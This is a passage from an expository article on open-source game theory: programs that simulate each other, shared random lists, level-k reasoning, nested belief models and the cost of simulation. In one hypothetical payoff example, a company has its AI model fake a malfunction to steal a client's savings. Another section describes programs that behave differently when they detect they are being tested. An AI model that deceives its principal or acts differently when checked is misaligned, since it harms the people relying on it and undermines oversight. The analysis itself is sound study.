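Since *f*(0) is below this limit, every later value stays within it. When ε is 0.1, the limit ε/(1 − ε) is 1/9, so the program has at least an 8 in 9 chance of never acting. The game finishes only if all three players act, and they draw their random numbers independently, so the chance that it finishes is at most 1 in 729.

| Stop probability ε | Branching number | Chance that one program stops | Expected simulations |
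|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1/99 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1/9 | infinite |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 2/3 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |

Making ε larger helps, but the expected number of simulations is finite only if the programs ignore each other more than half the time. Cooper and colleagues prove that any program that starts more than one simulation on average may run forever, no matter how it chooses the number.

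Players can sometimes sustain cooperation by simulating only one opponent each. Suppose that each of three players can either give 1 to everybody, including themselves, or defect by keeping 2. Each program gives without simulating anyone with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of its two opponents at random and copies it. If player 1 defects with probability *q*, the other two each defect with probability *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because they may copy player 1 or each other. On average, player 1 gains *q* by defecting and loses 2*q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) when the others defect, so defecting doesn't pay if ε is at most 1/3.

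That works because the players can punish a defector by defecting themselves, without knowing who started it. Cooper and colleagues also describe a game in which the players do need to know who started it. The players are in effect a referee and two workers. Each worker can give 3 to each of the three players, including herself, or keep 8, so a worker who defects gains 5. She loses 3 if the other worker defects in return, and another 3 if the referee takes 3 from her and gives it to the other worker. Only the two punishments together outweigh the gain. A referee who simulates one worker at random and sees her defect can't tell whether she started it or was responding to the other worker. If he fines the wrong one, the 3 goes to the worker who defected first.

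### A shared list of random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop at the same depth. They give every player's program the same list of random numbers as an input. A program can then control the random numbers in its simulations by choosing which list to pass to them.

Suppose that ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.52, 0.81, 0.34, 0.07. Each program reads the list until it finds a number below 0.1. Here that is the fourth number, so the program treats itself as being in round 4 of an imaginary repeated game. To compute what happened in round 3, it simulates all the programs, including itself, on the same list without its first number. The simulated programs find 0.07 in third place, so they treat themselves as being in round 3. Removing two numbers gives round 2, and removing three gives round 1, where 0.07 comes first and the programs act without simulating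 further.

No branch can be more than three levels deep here, however many players there are. A copy can't determine how many numbers are missing from the front of its list, so it can't determine whether it is real or simulated. If the players use different stop probabilities, the programs still finish, because they all stop by the first number below the smallest ε.

Every program now sees the complete history and can tell who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs when ε is small enough. The theorem is similar to Tennenholtz's but also covers outcomes in which the players coordinate using randomness, and the programs respond to an opponent's behavior rather than the text of its code.

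A player's real move could still differ from its simulated move if the player uses private random numbers, so the programs have to punish private randomness. Oesterheld told Filan that this makes sense if a thief is choosing at random which of twenty resources to steal, but seems odd if a player is choosing a password, since without private randomness everybody else could work the password out.

The players also need to agree on a list. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random string into their program, and that the programs combine the strings into one. No player can influence the result if the others pick their strings fairly. But a list generated from a finite string has a last possible round. A program that knew it was in that round would know it was real and could safely defect, although this matters less as the strings get longer.

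This solution is hard to apply to civilizations that have never been in contact, because they have no common coin to toss. They could all use the digits of some mathematical constant, but then everyone could work out in advance which round was real.

### Simulating together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the players share a device that simulates their whole interaction and shows both of them the result before they choose.

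One simulation is not enough to make the agents cooperate. Agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real, because the simulated agents didn't watch one. Nothing they do can now influence the other's choice, so both defect. The situation is like a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents use the device too, and the agents they simulate, and so on. Each time an agent tries to use it, there is a small chance, perhaps 1%, that the device fails to run. When it fails, the agents at that level have to act immediately. The simulations then finish one after another from the bottom up, and the agents at each level see everything that happened below them. With a 1% chance of failure, there are on average 99 simulated pairs of agents for each real pair, and an agent can't tell which pair it belongs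 to.

Suppose both agents use grim trigger, and one of them has seen only cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier, it gains 1 by defecting if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above will see it defect and respond by defecting, and the real agent will get 1 instead of 3. If ε is the chance that the agent is real, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when ε ≤ 2(1 − ε), or ε ≤ 2/3, which is the same threshold as for two GroundedFairBots. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the setup is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, both for an outside observer and for an agent inside that is unsure whether it is real.

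The equivalence also has drawbacks, because repeated games have unfair equilibria. For example, an agent could use grim trigger to force another to accept being defected against whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

The argument also assumes that simulated agents care only about what happens in the real world. An agent that cared only about its own simulated world would have no reason to cooperate, because the agents above it can't affect that world. This matters for acausal trade, where a simulated civilization that values animals might care more about the animals around it than about those in a world it has never seen. GroundedFairBot avoids the problem because its programmer decides in advance what it and its copies will do.

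Cooper and colleagues describe their own programs as roughly a way to achieve joint simulation without the shared device.

### What separate random numbers rule out

If there is no shared list, each program can use a private list and pass it to the copies it simulates. All the programs still finish, but each now simulates a different history. Oesterheld gave Filan an example of how this can go wrong. In one player's simulation, Alice defects, and the other two players catch her and join forces against her. In another player's simulation, everybody cooperates. In the real game, the first player is then the only one to punish Alice.

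To show how much this matters, Cooper and colleagues use a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces:

- If all three share, each gets 10.
- A pirate who runs off gets 14, and those left behind get nothing. No more than two can get away.
- If two pirates hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. One lawyer is no help against a pirate who runs off.

To punish a pirate for running off, both of the others must hire a lawyer. With a shared list, they can do this together, and all three pirates share the gold. Without a shared list, the first pirate can run off three-quarters of the time, using a number on his list that stays the same in every round of any one simulated history. Each of the others then has a 3/4 chance of seeing him run off in every round and a 1/4 chance of seeing him run off in none. What each sees is independent of what the other sees and of what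 the first pirate actually does.

The chance that both hire a lawyer is 9/16, and then the first pirate gets 9. The rest of the time he gets 14 if he really runs off and 10 if he doesn't, which averages 13. Altogether he expects

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 he would get by sharing. If the others respond by running off themselves, he still expects about 10.66.

A cleverer program can't solve this by simulation alone. Cooper and colleagues' proof covers any programs that use the others only by running them and that would still finish if one of the others were replaced. Each such program has a level, the greatest depth its simulations reach, which depends on its random numbers. If a pirate runs off only when his level is at least *t*, the others can notice this only when their own level is at least *t* + 1.

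Let *t* be the highest level that pirate 1 reaches at least three-quarters of the time, and suppose he runs off whenever he reaches it. He gains 4 when he gets away with it and loses 1 when both of the others hire a lawyer. Even if pirate 3 always notices, deterring pirate 1 requires pirate 2 to reach level *t* + 1 at least three-quarters of the time. But then pirate 2 could run off at that level, and deterring him requires pirate 1 to reach level *t* + 2 at least three-quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of *t*. This argument resembles the step-counting argument against exact mutual prediction, but uses probabilities.

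This limit doesn't apply to every game. Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which a player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In these games, it doesn't matter whether the punishments coincide. For example, the referee and the two workers can cooperate if ε is below 1/6. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here also has this form, since one player's gift is worth 3 to the other whatever the other does. A trade in which one civilization makes some objects and another looks after some animals would also have it, if the value of each good doesn't depend on the other.

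In some games, the players can avoid a regress if only one of them simulates the other. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If player 2 keeps everything a quarter of the time, and player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 expects $2.25 instead of the $2 from always returning $4. Player 1 can remove this advantage by running player 2's program twice with different random numbers and sending the money only if both runs return $4. This causes no regress as long as player 2 submits a program that always returns $4 without simulating anyone.

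### Running the same simulation only once

Programs with private lists are certain to finish, but not necessarily quickly. Each program simulates every player in every earlier round, and each simulated copy does the same. With three players, a program in round 2 starts 3 simulations in all, a program in round 3 starts 15, and a program in round 4 starts 63. With ε = 0.1, the average round is 10, and a program in that round starts 262,143 simulations.

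Each extra round multiplies the number of simulations by about four but lowers the probability of getting that far by only 10%, so the expected running time is infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove that this happens whenever at least two players have a stop probability below 1/2, even in a two-player game.

Nearly all of these simulations are duplicates. Copies of the same player in the same round receive the same list and do the same thing, so in round 10 there are only 27 different simulations, one for each of three players in nine earlier rounds. A program can run each of these once, store the result and reuse it, which is called memoization. The expected running time is then finite and grows no faster than some power of 1/ε, as long as each player's rule for responding to a history doesn't take too long to run. For instance, if the rule takes time proportional to the length of the history,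 the expected time grows at most with the square of 1/ε.

Memoization works because the programs control the random numbers in their simulations. In the earlier three-player scheme, every copy drew new numbers, so two runs of the same simulation could differ and a stored result couldn't replace a new run. If each player's list of random numbers is private, memoization works only within that player's computation, because other players' copies use different lists. How many times an agent runs the same simulation could also matter for counting the minds it creates.

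### Testing for niceness instead

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post from 2026, describes an attempt to avoid nested simulation by testing whether an opponent is "nice", meaning that it won't try to exploit a program it believes will cooperate. A program that cooperates with nice opponents and defects against the rest would itself be nice, so two such programs should cooperate without simulating each other.

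The first test runs the opponent against CooperateBot and checks whether the opponent cooperates. GroundedFairBot passes after two quick steps. But an opponent can detect a program like CooperateBot, which never examines its opponent, by running that program with no opponent. CooperateBot still cooperates, while a program that needs to examine its opponent crashes. An opponent can therefore cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against the tester. Any test that uses a simple stand-in has this weakness, because the opponent can read the code of whatever it is playing against.

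The second test edits the opponent's code instead. It inserts "cooperate" wherever the opponent would simulate the tester, and checks whether the edited program could still defect. GroundedFairBot passes again, since it now cooperates in both cases. An opponent could easily fool the first version of this test by cooperating only if the tester cooperates with DefectBot, which a sensible tester won't do. The edit replaced that check with "cooperate" too, so the opponent passed and then defected in the real game. The fix is to replace only the simulations of how the tester acts toward this particular opponent.

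The test still fails when the tester meets its own copy. The copy's code contains no simulations to replace, so the test is inconclusive and both programs defect. The test can also wrongly pass an opponent that simulates the tester, copies its move if the simulation finishes within one second, and otherwise defects. This opponent passes because its edited code has nothing slow left in it, but if the tester takes more than a second to simulate, the opponent will defect even though the tester was going to cooperate.

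GroundedFairBot can lose to the same opponent for the same reason if its chain of simulations takes too long. A comment on the post suggests giving every program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it can pass to the programs it simulates. Every chain would then end within a known time, but a program that ran out of steps would have to act without knowing what its opponent would do.

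## What is lost by stopping early or modeling deeper levels crudely?

Agents can also end the regress by fixing the number of levels in advance and assuming something simple about the innermost agent. That assumption will usually be wrong. In some games the error has almost disappeared by the time it reaches the agent's own decision, but in others it determines that decision.

The simplest version is level-k reasoning, mentioned in the first section. A level-0 player follows a rule that ignores others' reasoning, such as choosing at random, and a player at any higher level plays the best response to players one level below. Players in a Nash equilibrium predict each other correctly, but a level-k player is guaranteed to predict correctly only if the others are exactly one level below.

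### Errors that shrink and errors that don't

Suppose everyone in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is about 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33, a level-2 player guesses 22 and a level-3 player guesses 15. The guesses fall toward 0 as the level rises, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

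Now suppose that the assumption about level 0 is badly wrong, and that level-0 players all choose 100:

| Level | Guess if level 0 averages 50 | Guess if level 0 averages 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 33 | 67 |
| **2** | 22 | 44 |
| **3** | 15 | 30 |
| **5** | 7 | 13 |
| **10** | 1 | 2 |

Each level passes on only two-thirds of the error from the level below. In general, if changing a prediction by some amount changes the best response by at most *c* times that amount, an error of *e* at the bottom becomes an error of at most *c*ᵏ*e* after *k* levels. When *c* is less than 1, the error shrinks toward zero as levels are added, and every starting assumption leads to the same fixed point.

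Under these conditions, an agent can also use cruder models at deeper levels. To get her own guess right to within 1, a player can be wrong by 1.5 about what the others will guess, by 7.6 about the guess five levels down, or by 57 about the guess ten levels down, where assuming 50 is good enough. Errors at several levels add up, but an error of *e* at every level changes her guess by at most *e*(2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …), which is 2*e*.

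If the target is four-thirds of the average, *c* is 4/3 and errors grow. A player who starts from 0 stays at 0 at every level, but one who starts from 1 reaches the maximum of 100 at level 17.

The chase between Holmes and Moriarty is worse, because the answer never settles. Start with two men who both simply ride to Dover, and let each man at every later level respond to the other man one level down:

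| Level | Holmes | Moriarty |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Dover | Dover |
| **1** | Canterbury | Dover |
| **2** | Canterbury | Canterbury |
| **3** | Dover | Canterbury |
| **4** | Dover | Dover |

Level 4 is the same as level 0, so the pattern repeats every four levels. A Holmes who stops at level 1,000 goes to Dover, and one who stops at level 1,001 gets off at Canterbury.

In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes is at level 2 and Moriarty is at level 1. At level 3, Holmes would have ridden on to Dover and met Moriarty there. Holmes always escapes if he is one level above Moriarty, but always gets caught if he is three levels above him.

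Errors don't shrink here because each man's response is all or nothing. Suppose instead that both men start from even odds and respond gradually. Moriarty becomes half a percentage point likelier to go to Dover for every point by which Holmes's chance of going there exceeds 40%. Holmes becomes half a point less likely to go there for every point by which Moriarty's chance exceeds 60%. If the chain begins with a Holmes who is certain to go to Dover, Moriarty goes there with probability 80%, the next Holmes with 40%, the next Moriarty with 50% and the next Holmes with 55%. The probabilities approach 56% for Moriarty and 52% for Holmes. The disadvantage of responding gradually is that a Moriarty who knew for certain that Holmes was going to Dover would still miss him a fifth of the time.

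Agents that give only if they expect the other to give are a borderline case, with *c* equal to 1. Each level copies the one below, so the assumption about the innermost agent reaches the top unchanged, however long the chain is. If each agent instead gives without simulating with probability ε, it passes on only 1 − ε of an error. Two GroundedFairBots that had a maximum depth of *k* and assumed that the innermost agent defects would still each cooperate with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.1, that is 65% at 10 levels and 99.5% at 50.

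For other yes-or-no decisions, the effect of a prediction error depends on how close the estimate is to the point where the answer changes. In the trade from the first section, A should give if B's prediction is right with probability above two-thirds. An error of 20 points makes no difference if A estimates 95%, but an error of 5 points can reverse the decision if A estimates 70%. Trading partners both benefit from being easy to predict, so they have a reason to stay far from the threshold. Holmes and Moriarty push each other toward their thresholds, since at their equilibrium odds neither man prefers one station to the other.

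### How many levels do people use?

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the guessing game for four rounds with ten groups of 15 to 18 people, seated far apart in a classroom. The target was half the average guess in three groups, two-thirds in four and four-thirds in three. The winner of each round got 20 German marks, about $13, and everyone saw all the numbers after each round.

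In the first round, the average guess was 27 when the target was half the average, 37 when it was two-thirds, and 60 when it was four-thirds. When the target was half or two-thirds of the average, nobody chose 0, only 6% chose a number below 10, and almost half of the guesses were close to what a level-1 or level-2 player would choose. In all the sessions, only 6% to 10% of the guesses matched level 3 or higher.

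Stopping at level 2 was also about the best anyone could do. The winning number was around 13.5 when the target was half the average and around 25 when it was two-thirds. A player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium and chose 0 would have lost.

The guesses moved toward the equilibrium in later rounds mainly because their starting point fell, rather than because people learned to think more deeply. When Nagel counted levels from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth in every round. She found that a simpler rule fitted the changes better: people who had guessed too high compared with the last average went lower relative to the next one, and people who had guessed too low went higher. On average, 73% of the adjustments followed this rule.

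A level-k player believes, oddly, that everyone else is exactly one level below. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels in the right proportions, and ignores only people at the same level or higher. The number of steps of reasoning people take follows a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average. With an average of 1.5 steps, 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more.

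In the two-thirds game, this gives guesses of 50, 33, 27, 24, 23 and 22 for players who take zero to five steps. The guesses level off because even a player who takes many steps expects most others to take few. Camerer and colleagues point out that, for large *k*, players who take *k* and *k* + 1 steps have nearly the same beliefs, make the same choices and earn the same, so there is no reason to think further.

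The same mixing can stop the chase from cycling. Suppose that level-0 players choose a station at random and the average player takes 1.5 steps of reasoning. About 45% of Holmeses then go to Dover, which is above the 40% at which Moriarty prefers to go there. So every Moriarty who takes at least one step goes to Dover, every Holmes who takes at least two gets off at Canterbury, and further steps don't change either choice. This depends on the average, though. If it were 3 steps, a Moriarty who took four or more would also get off at Canterbury and catch the Holmeses who stopped there.

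Camerer and colleagues discuss a game in which each player decides whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them, and entering is better than staying out only if there is room. In the level-k model, if all the players at one level enter, all the players at the next level stay out. In experiments, however, the number who enter is usually close to the number the market can hold, even though the players can't communicate. In the cognitive hierarchy model, this happens because people who think further enter when they expect too few of the others to enter, and stay out when they expect too many.

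Across 24 guessing-game data sets, the estimated average number of steps of reasoning had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.6 for American high school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In one version of the game, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person per round roughly doubled the estimate. Sixty estimates from other kinds of games had a median of 1.55.

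These numbers don't directly measure how far people can think. A game theorist who guesses 22 may be able to reason to the equilibrium but expect other players to stop early. Camerer and colleagues also note that the estimate sometimes rises when experimenters ask people what they expect others to do. And the model failed badly in three games where many people chose an equilibrium strategy that no number of steps leads to.

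People may also respond gradually, as in the version of the chase that settled. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) found significant experimental evidence that people choose partly at random but favor options with higher payoffs. It also found that, in some games, people underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs.

### What deeper reasoning earns

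De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested how much each extra level of modeling helps by having simulated players compete. A zero-order player expects its opponent to repeat its most frequent moves. A first-order player also considers that its opponent may be predicting it this way, a second-order player also considers that its opponent may be a first-order player, and so on up to the fourth order. After every round, each player gives more weight to the order of reasoning that has predicted correctly, so a second-order player can behave like a first-order one when that works better.

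De Weerd and colleagues had players face the same opponent for 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and averaged the results over 500 such matches. First-order players mostly beat zero-order ones, and second-order players beat first-order ones nearly as clearly. Third-order players had only a small advantage over second-order ones. Fourth-order players had no advantage over third-order ones, and the player that learned faster usually won.

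This could be because the game has only three possible moves, so predictions soon start repeating. But the result was much the same in a version with five moves, and in a bidding game where each player has five tokens and can use each only once. The advantage of deeper reasoning was smaller in another five-move version, where each move loses to two others, which makes the opponent harder to predict.

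According to de Weerd and colleagues, third-order players gain so little because their opponents become confused. Both players start with simple play and move to higher orders of reasoning as each notices what the other is doing. Eventually none of the second-order player's predictions work, so it loses confidence in them and returns to simple play. The third-order player adapts to this, which makes it predictable to the second-order player again. Because the second-order player keeps changing its approach, the third-order player never forms a stable model of it.

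This result therefore applies to opponents who meet repeatedly and learn from each other's moves. If Holmes and Moriarty meet only once and Holmes knows Moriarty's level, being one level higher helps him as much at level 50 as at level 2. De Weerd and colleagues also found that in simple games, remembering more of an opponent's past moves seems to help more than modeling its mind.

In all the games in these simulations, one player could win only at the other's expense. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) simulated trading, where both sides can gain. It found that first-order players made better offers and that second-order players did better still, because they considered what rival traders might offer. Again, the results suggested diminishing returns above the second order. Trading is closer to acausal trade than the earlier games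 are, but the simulated traders could see one another's offers.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Holmes and Moriarty both know the timetable and what the other wants. Modeling takes much more work when agents have seen different things, because one agent's model of another then has to include what the other may have observed.

Artificial intelligence researchers describe a single agent with incomplete information as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, updates them after each observation and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward over time. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended this to agents that model each other. In an interactive POMDP, an agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a physical state and a model of the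 other agent, and that model can include the other agent's beliefs about the first agent.

In one of their examples, agents A and B each face a pair of doors, one of which hides a tiger. An agent can listen for growls before opening a door, but the tiger may move whenever either agent opens one. A therefore needs to judge whether B has heard enough to open a door, which depends partly on what B thinks A has done.

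The nesting must end somewhere for an agent to compute anything. In a finitely nested interactive POMDP, an agent at level *l* has beliefs about models of the other agent at level *l* − 1, and so on down. An agent can also use non-strategic models, which don't describe the other as reasoning at all. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives two examples: a machine that follows fixed rules for moving among a few internal states, and a player who expects others to choose each action as often as they have in the past. De Weerd and colleagues' zero-order players resemble the second.

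With this approach, the agents don't have to agree on a fixed point. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi present it as a way around the problem of games with several equilibria. However, the agents have to store and update all the nested beliefs.

The computation needed to model every level in full grows exponentially with depth. Suppose A thinks that B could be in any of ten states of mind. To predict B, A has to work out what B would do in each. If B in each state of mind also considers ten possible versions of A, there are 100 models at depth 2, 1,000 at depth 3 and a million at depth 6. Storing results for reuse (memoization) helps only if the same model comes up more than once. The number of models also grows over time, because A doesn't see what B observes, and each new observation B might have made adds to the states of mind A has to consider.

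Level-k reasoning avoids this growth because it has only one model of each player at each level. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) uses a similar shortcut for agents with incomplete information. An agent plans with what it knows, but predicts the other agent as if that agent could see the whole situation. It therefore doesn't have to guess what the other has observed, and prediction time grows only in proportion to the depth.

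This model is deliberately inaccurate about the other agent, but the paper proves limits on how much this hurts performance, and the limits tighten as the errors in predicting the other agent shrink. The approximation works well when the agents can sense and act precisely. In tests, overestimating what the other agent could see made the planning more robust.

Tasha Kim's *Geometric Belief Spaces for Robust Multi-Agent Belief Dynamics* (in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the nesting with a single compact description of a whole group. Each agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, and Kim represents all of these beliefs as one point in a space with few dimensions. The point moves as agents adjust their beliefs toward those of their neighbors and toward what they have observed.

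In Kim's tests with up to 40 agents, the time per update with Kim's method grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With a method that used two levels of nesting, it grew almost with the square of that number, and at 40 agents Kim's method was 17 times as fast. When 15 agents searched for hidden targets, Kim's method succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 70% for the nested method and 80% for simply averaging the agents' beliefs. When 40% of the observations were misleading, 95% of agents chose the right option with Kim's method, compared with 76% with averaging. But each of these results comes from only ten runs, and Kim estimates that the success rates could be off by about 20 percentage points either way.

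The method also leaves out agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs, which are most of what makes mutual prediction difficult. It covers what agents believe about the world, and Kim leaves open how to add the rest. The agents also influence each other by communicating, which separate civilizations cannot do.

### Being one level behind

An agent with a fixed depth is predictable to anyone who can go one level deeper. If Holmes knows Moriarty's level, he can always choose the station Moriarty doesn't. With the payoffs from 1944, Moriarty then gets 0 or −50 instead of the 40 he could expect at the equilibrium odds.

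Randomizing protects Moriarty completely, but it also prevents him from exploiting a predictable Holmes. De Weerd and colleagues make this point about rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent. In programming competitions for the game, random play therefore earns only an average score. The program that won in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same.

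A player can compromise by acting on a prediction only some of the time. If Moriarty uses the equilibrium odds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes where he thinks Holmes will be, his expected payoff is 46 when his prediction is right, 36 when he wrongly predicts Dover, and 31 when he wrongly predicts Canterbury. Holmes can't hold him to less than 31, even by reasoning more deeply and knowing exactly what Moriarty is doing. Relying on the prediction more often would raise Moriarty's payoff when it is right and lower it when it is wrong.

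In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can randomize the depth of its simulations instead of its choice between giving and keeping. Randomizing the choice doesn't help, because keeping is always better when the other player's choice is fixed.

Suppose that A's program simulates B to a maximum depth of 10 and copies B's simulated move. The copy of A inside that simulation has a limit of 9, the next has 8, and the innermost cooperates without simulating anyone. B, who can read A's code, can submit a program that cooperates with any copy of A whose limit is below 10 and defects against the original. B cooperates in A's simulation, so A cooperates and gets 0, while B defects and gets 4. Raising the limit to 1,000 wouldn't help, since B would only need to change one number.

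GroundedFairBot doesn't have this weakness, because it has no counter for B to read. But it is protected only if B can't predict A's random numbers. If B knew that A was about to stop without simulating, B could safely defect.

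## Would agents choose to model each other in depth?

The programs described so far read, ran and analyzed one another without any reduction in their payoffs. Real modeling takes time and computing power, and an agent might do better to save them. Suppose that each layer of reasoning about an opponent subtracts *c* from a player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore their opponents, so they have no deduction. The deduction is *c* for FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and 2*c* for PrudentBot, which also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot.

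However small *c* is, two FairBots are no longer an equilibrium. Against FairBot, CooperateBot gets 3 and another FairBot gets only 3 − *c*, so a player who expects to meet a FairBot should stop checking. But the best program against CooperateBot is DefectBot, which gets 4 without checking. Two PrudentBots are not an equilibrium either, because either player could gain *c* by switching to FairBot. Among these four programs, the only equilibrium pair is two DefectBots, which get 1 each.

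Cooperation can survive if the players choose their programs at random. Suppose the other player submits CooperateBot with probability *p*, PrudentBot with probability *q* and otherwise FairBot. The expected payoffs are then:

| Program | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 − 3*q* |
| **FairBot** | 3 − *c* |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 + *p* − 2*c* |
| **DefectBot** | 1 + 3*p* |

The first three payoffs are equal when *p* = *c* and *q* = *c*/3. If *c* is 0.03, both players submit CooperateBot 3% of the time, PrudentBot 1% of the time and FairBot 96% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is then 2.97, the same as two FairBots would get. A DefectBot would get only 1.09 against this mix.

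CooperateBot avoids the reasoning needed to punish defectors by relying on FairBot to punish them. FairBot, in turn, relies on PrudentBot to punish players who never punish anyone. This doesn't require an endless series of punishers, each reasoning more than the last, because PrudentBot gains payoff by exploiting CooperateBot, and that gain exactly offsets the payoff it loses by reasoning more. No program of this family that reasons less can replace PrudentBot, since telling FairBot from CooperateBot takes a second layer of reasoning.

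The players could also end up in a worse equilibrium, because two DefectBots are still stable. In a population of DefectBots, a few FairBots would meet each other too rarely to make up for the payoff they lose by modeling. Computer simulations used slightly different payoffs and let programs multiply according to how well they scored. The cooperative mixture wasn't stable there either. But when modeling reduced payoffs only a little, nearly every starting mixture led to a cycle in which most programs were FairBots. A few CooperateBots would spread, PrudentBots would grow by exploiting them, FairBots would replace the PrudentBots, and the cycle would begin again. DefectBots stayed rare throughout.

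These results depend on penalizing programs only for the depth of their own reasoning, so FairBot incurs the same penalty for checking CooperateBot as for checking a far more complex program. If the penalty rose with the opponent's complexity, agents that wanted partners would have a reason to be simple.

### Paying to simulate

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, put a price on simulation instead. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting a company called Bobble manage it with an AI assistant. If Bobble is honest, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it. But Bobble could have the assistant fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can simulate the assistant first and then trust it only if it turns out to be honest. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game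 is:

| | Bobble is honest | Bobble cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts Bobble** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate Bobble, she walks out. She should trust Bobble only if the chance that it cheats is below 20%, but if she were certain to trust it, Bobble would cheat.

When Alice can simulate Bobble, there is a second equilibrium. Let *d* be the probability that Bobble cheats. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects 25 − 125*d* if she trusts Bobble blindly and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she simulates it, and these are equal when *d* is 7%. Bobble gets 25 by being honest. It gets 150 by cheating, but only if Alice trusts it blindly, so it is indifferent between honesty and cheating when she does that one time in six. Alice therefore simulates five times in six. She expects $16,250 and Bobble expects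 $25,000, where both would otherwise have got nothing.

Bobble has to cheat occasionally in this equilibrium. If it never did, Alice would learn nothing by simulating and would stop paying for it, and then Bobble would start to cheat. Cheaper simulation makes Bobble cheat less often, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more often. If simulation cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time and Alice would still simulate five times out of six. If it cost more than $20,000, she would do better to walk out.

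Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players whenever the only obstacle is that one can't trust the other. Suppose both would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the second player could publicly commit to an action. Then, if simulation reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that is better for both. The old equilibrium still exists, though, so Alice may still walk out.

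In other games, simulation does harm. If the players' interests are directly opposed, as in the chase between Holmes and Moriarty, only the simulator can gain. Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people are considering starting a business in which one would keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. The other would never risk guessing it, because a wrong guess means prison. But if he could simulate his partner choosing the password, he would steal the money, and his partner, knowing this, would refuse to start the business.

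The simulator can even be the one who loses:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player expects Left, chooses Down and gets 2. Suppose instead that the row player simulates the column player, without losing any payoff by doing so, and responds to the result. The column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and choose Up. The column player then gets 2 instead of 1, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2.

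These results all assume that only one player can simulate, that the simulation is perfectly reliable, and that the simulated player can't tell whether it is being simulated. If Bobble could simulate Alice too, it could find out whether she was about to check, and the regress would return.

### Committing before looking

An agent that responds to what it predicts can be worse off than one that can't predict at all. Aaronson's *Dude, it's like you read my mind* describes Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor that has never been wrong puts two closed boxes on a table. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the player to open only that box, and nothing if it expects the player to open both. The player keeps whatever is in the boxes they open.

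Gary Drescher, a writer on decision theory, proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor knows only in general terms how the player reasons, but the player can simulate the predictor step by step and find out whether the million is there before choosing. Either way, opening both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the player opens both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anyone, and leaves the first box empty. A player who couldn't simulate the predictor and opened only the first box would have received a million.

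Vladimir Slepnev, who found the proof that two FairBots cooperate, gave a formal version in which both sides search for proofs. The player has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms. The player can work out what the predictor does but can't prove that the predictor reasons correctly, so it treats the contents of the box as fixed and opens both boxes. If the player instead has the stronger axioms and the predictor has more computing power, the player can prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. It then knows that the box is full only if it leaves the other one closed, so it does that and gets the million. The player seems to do worse in the first case because it learns the prediction without being able to see why it would be right.

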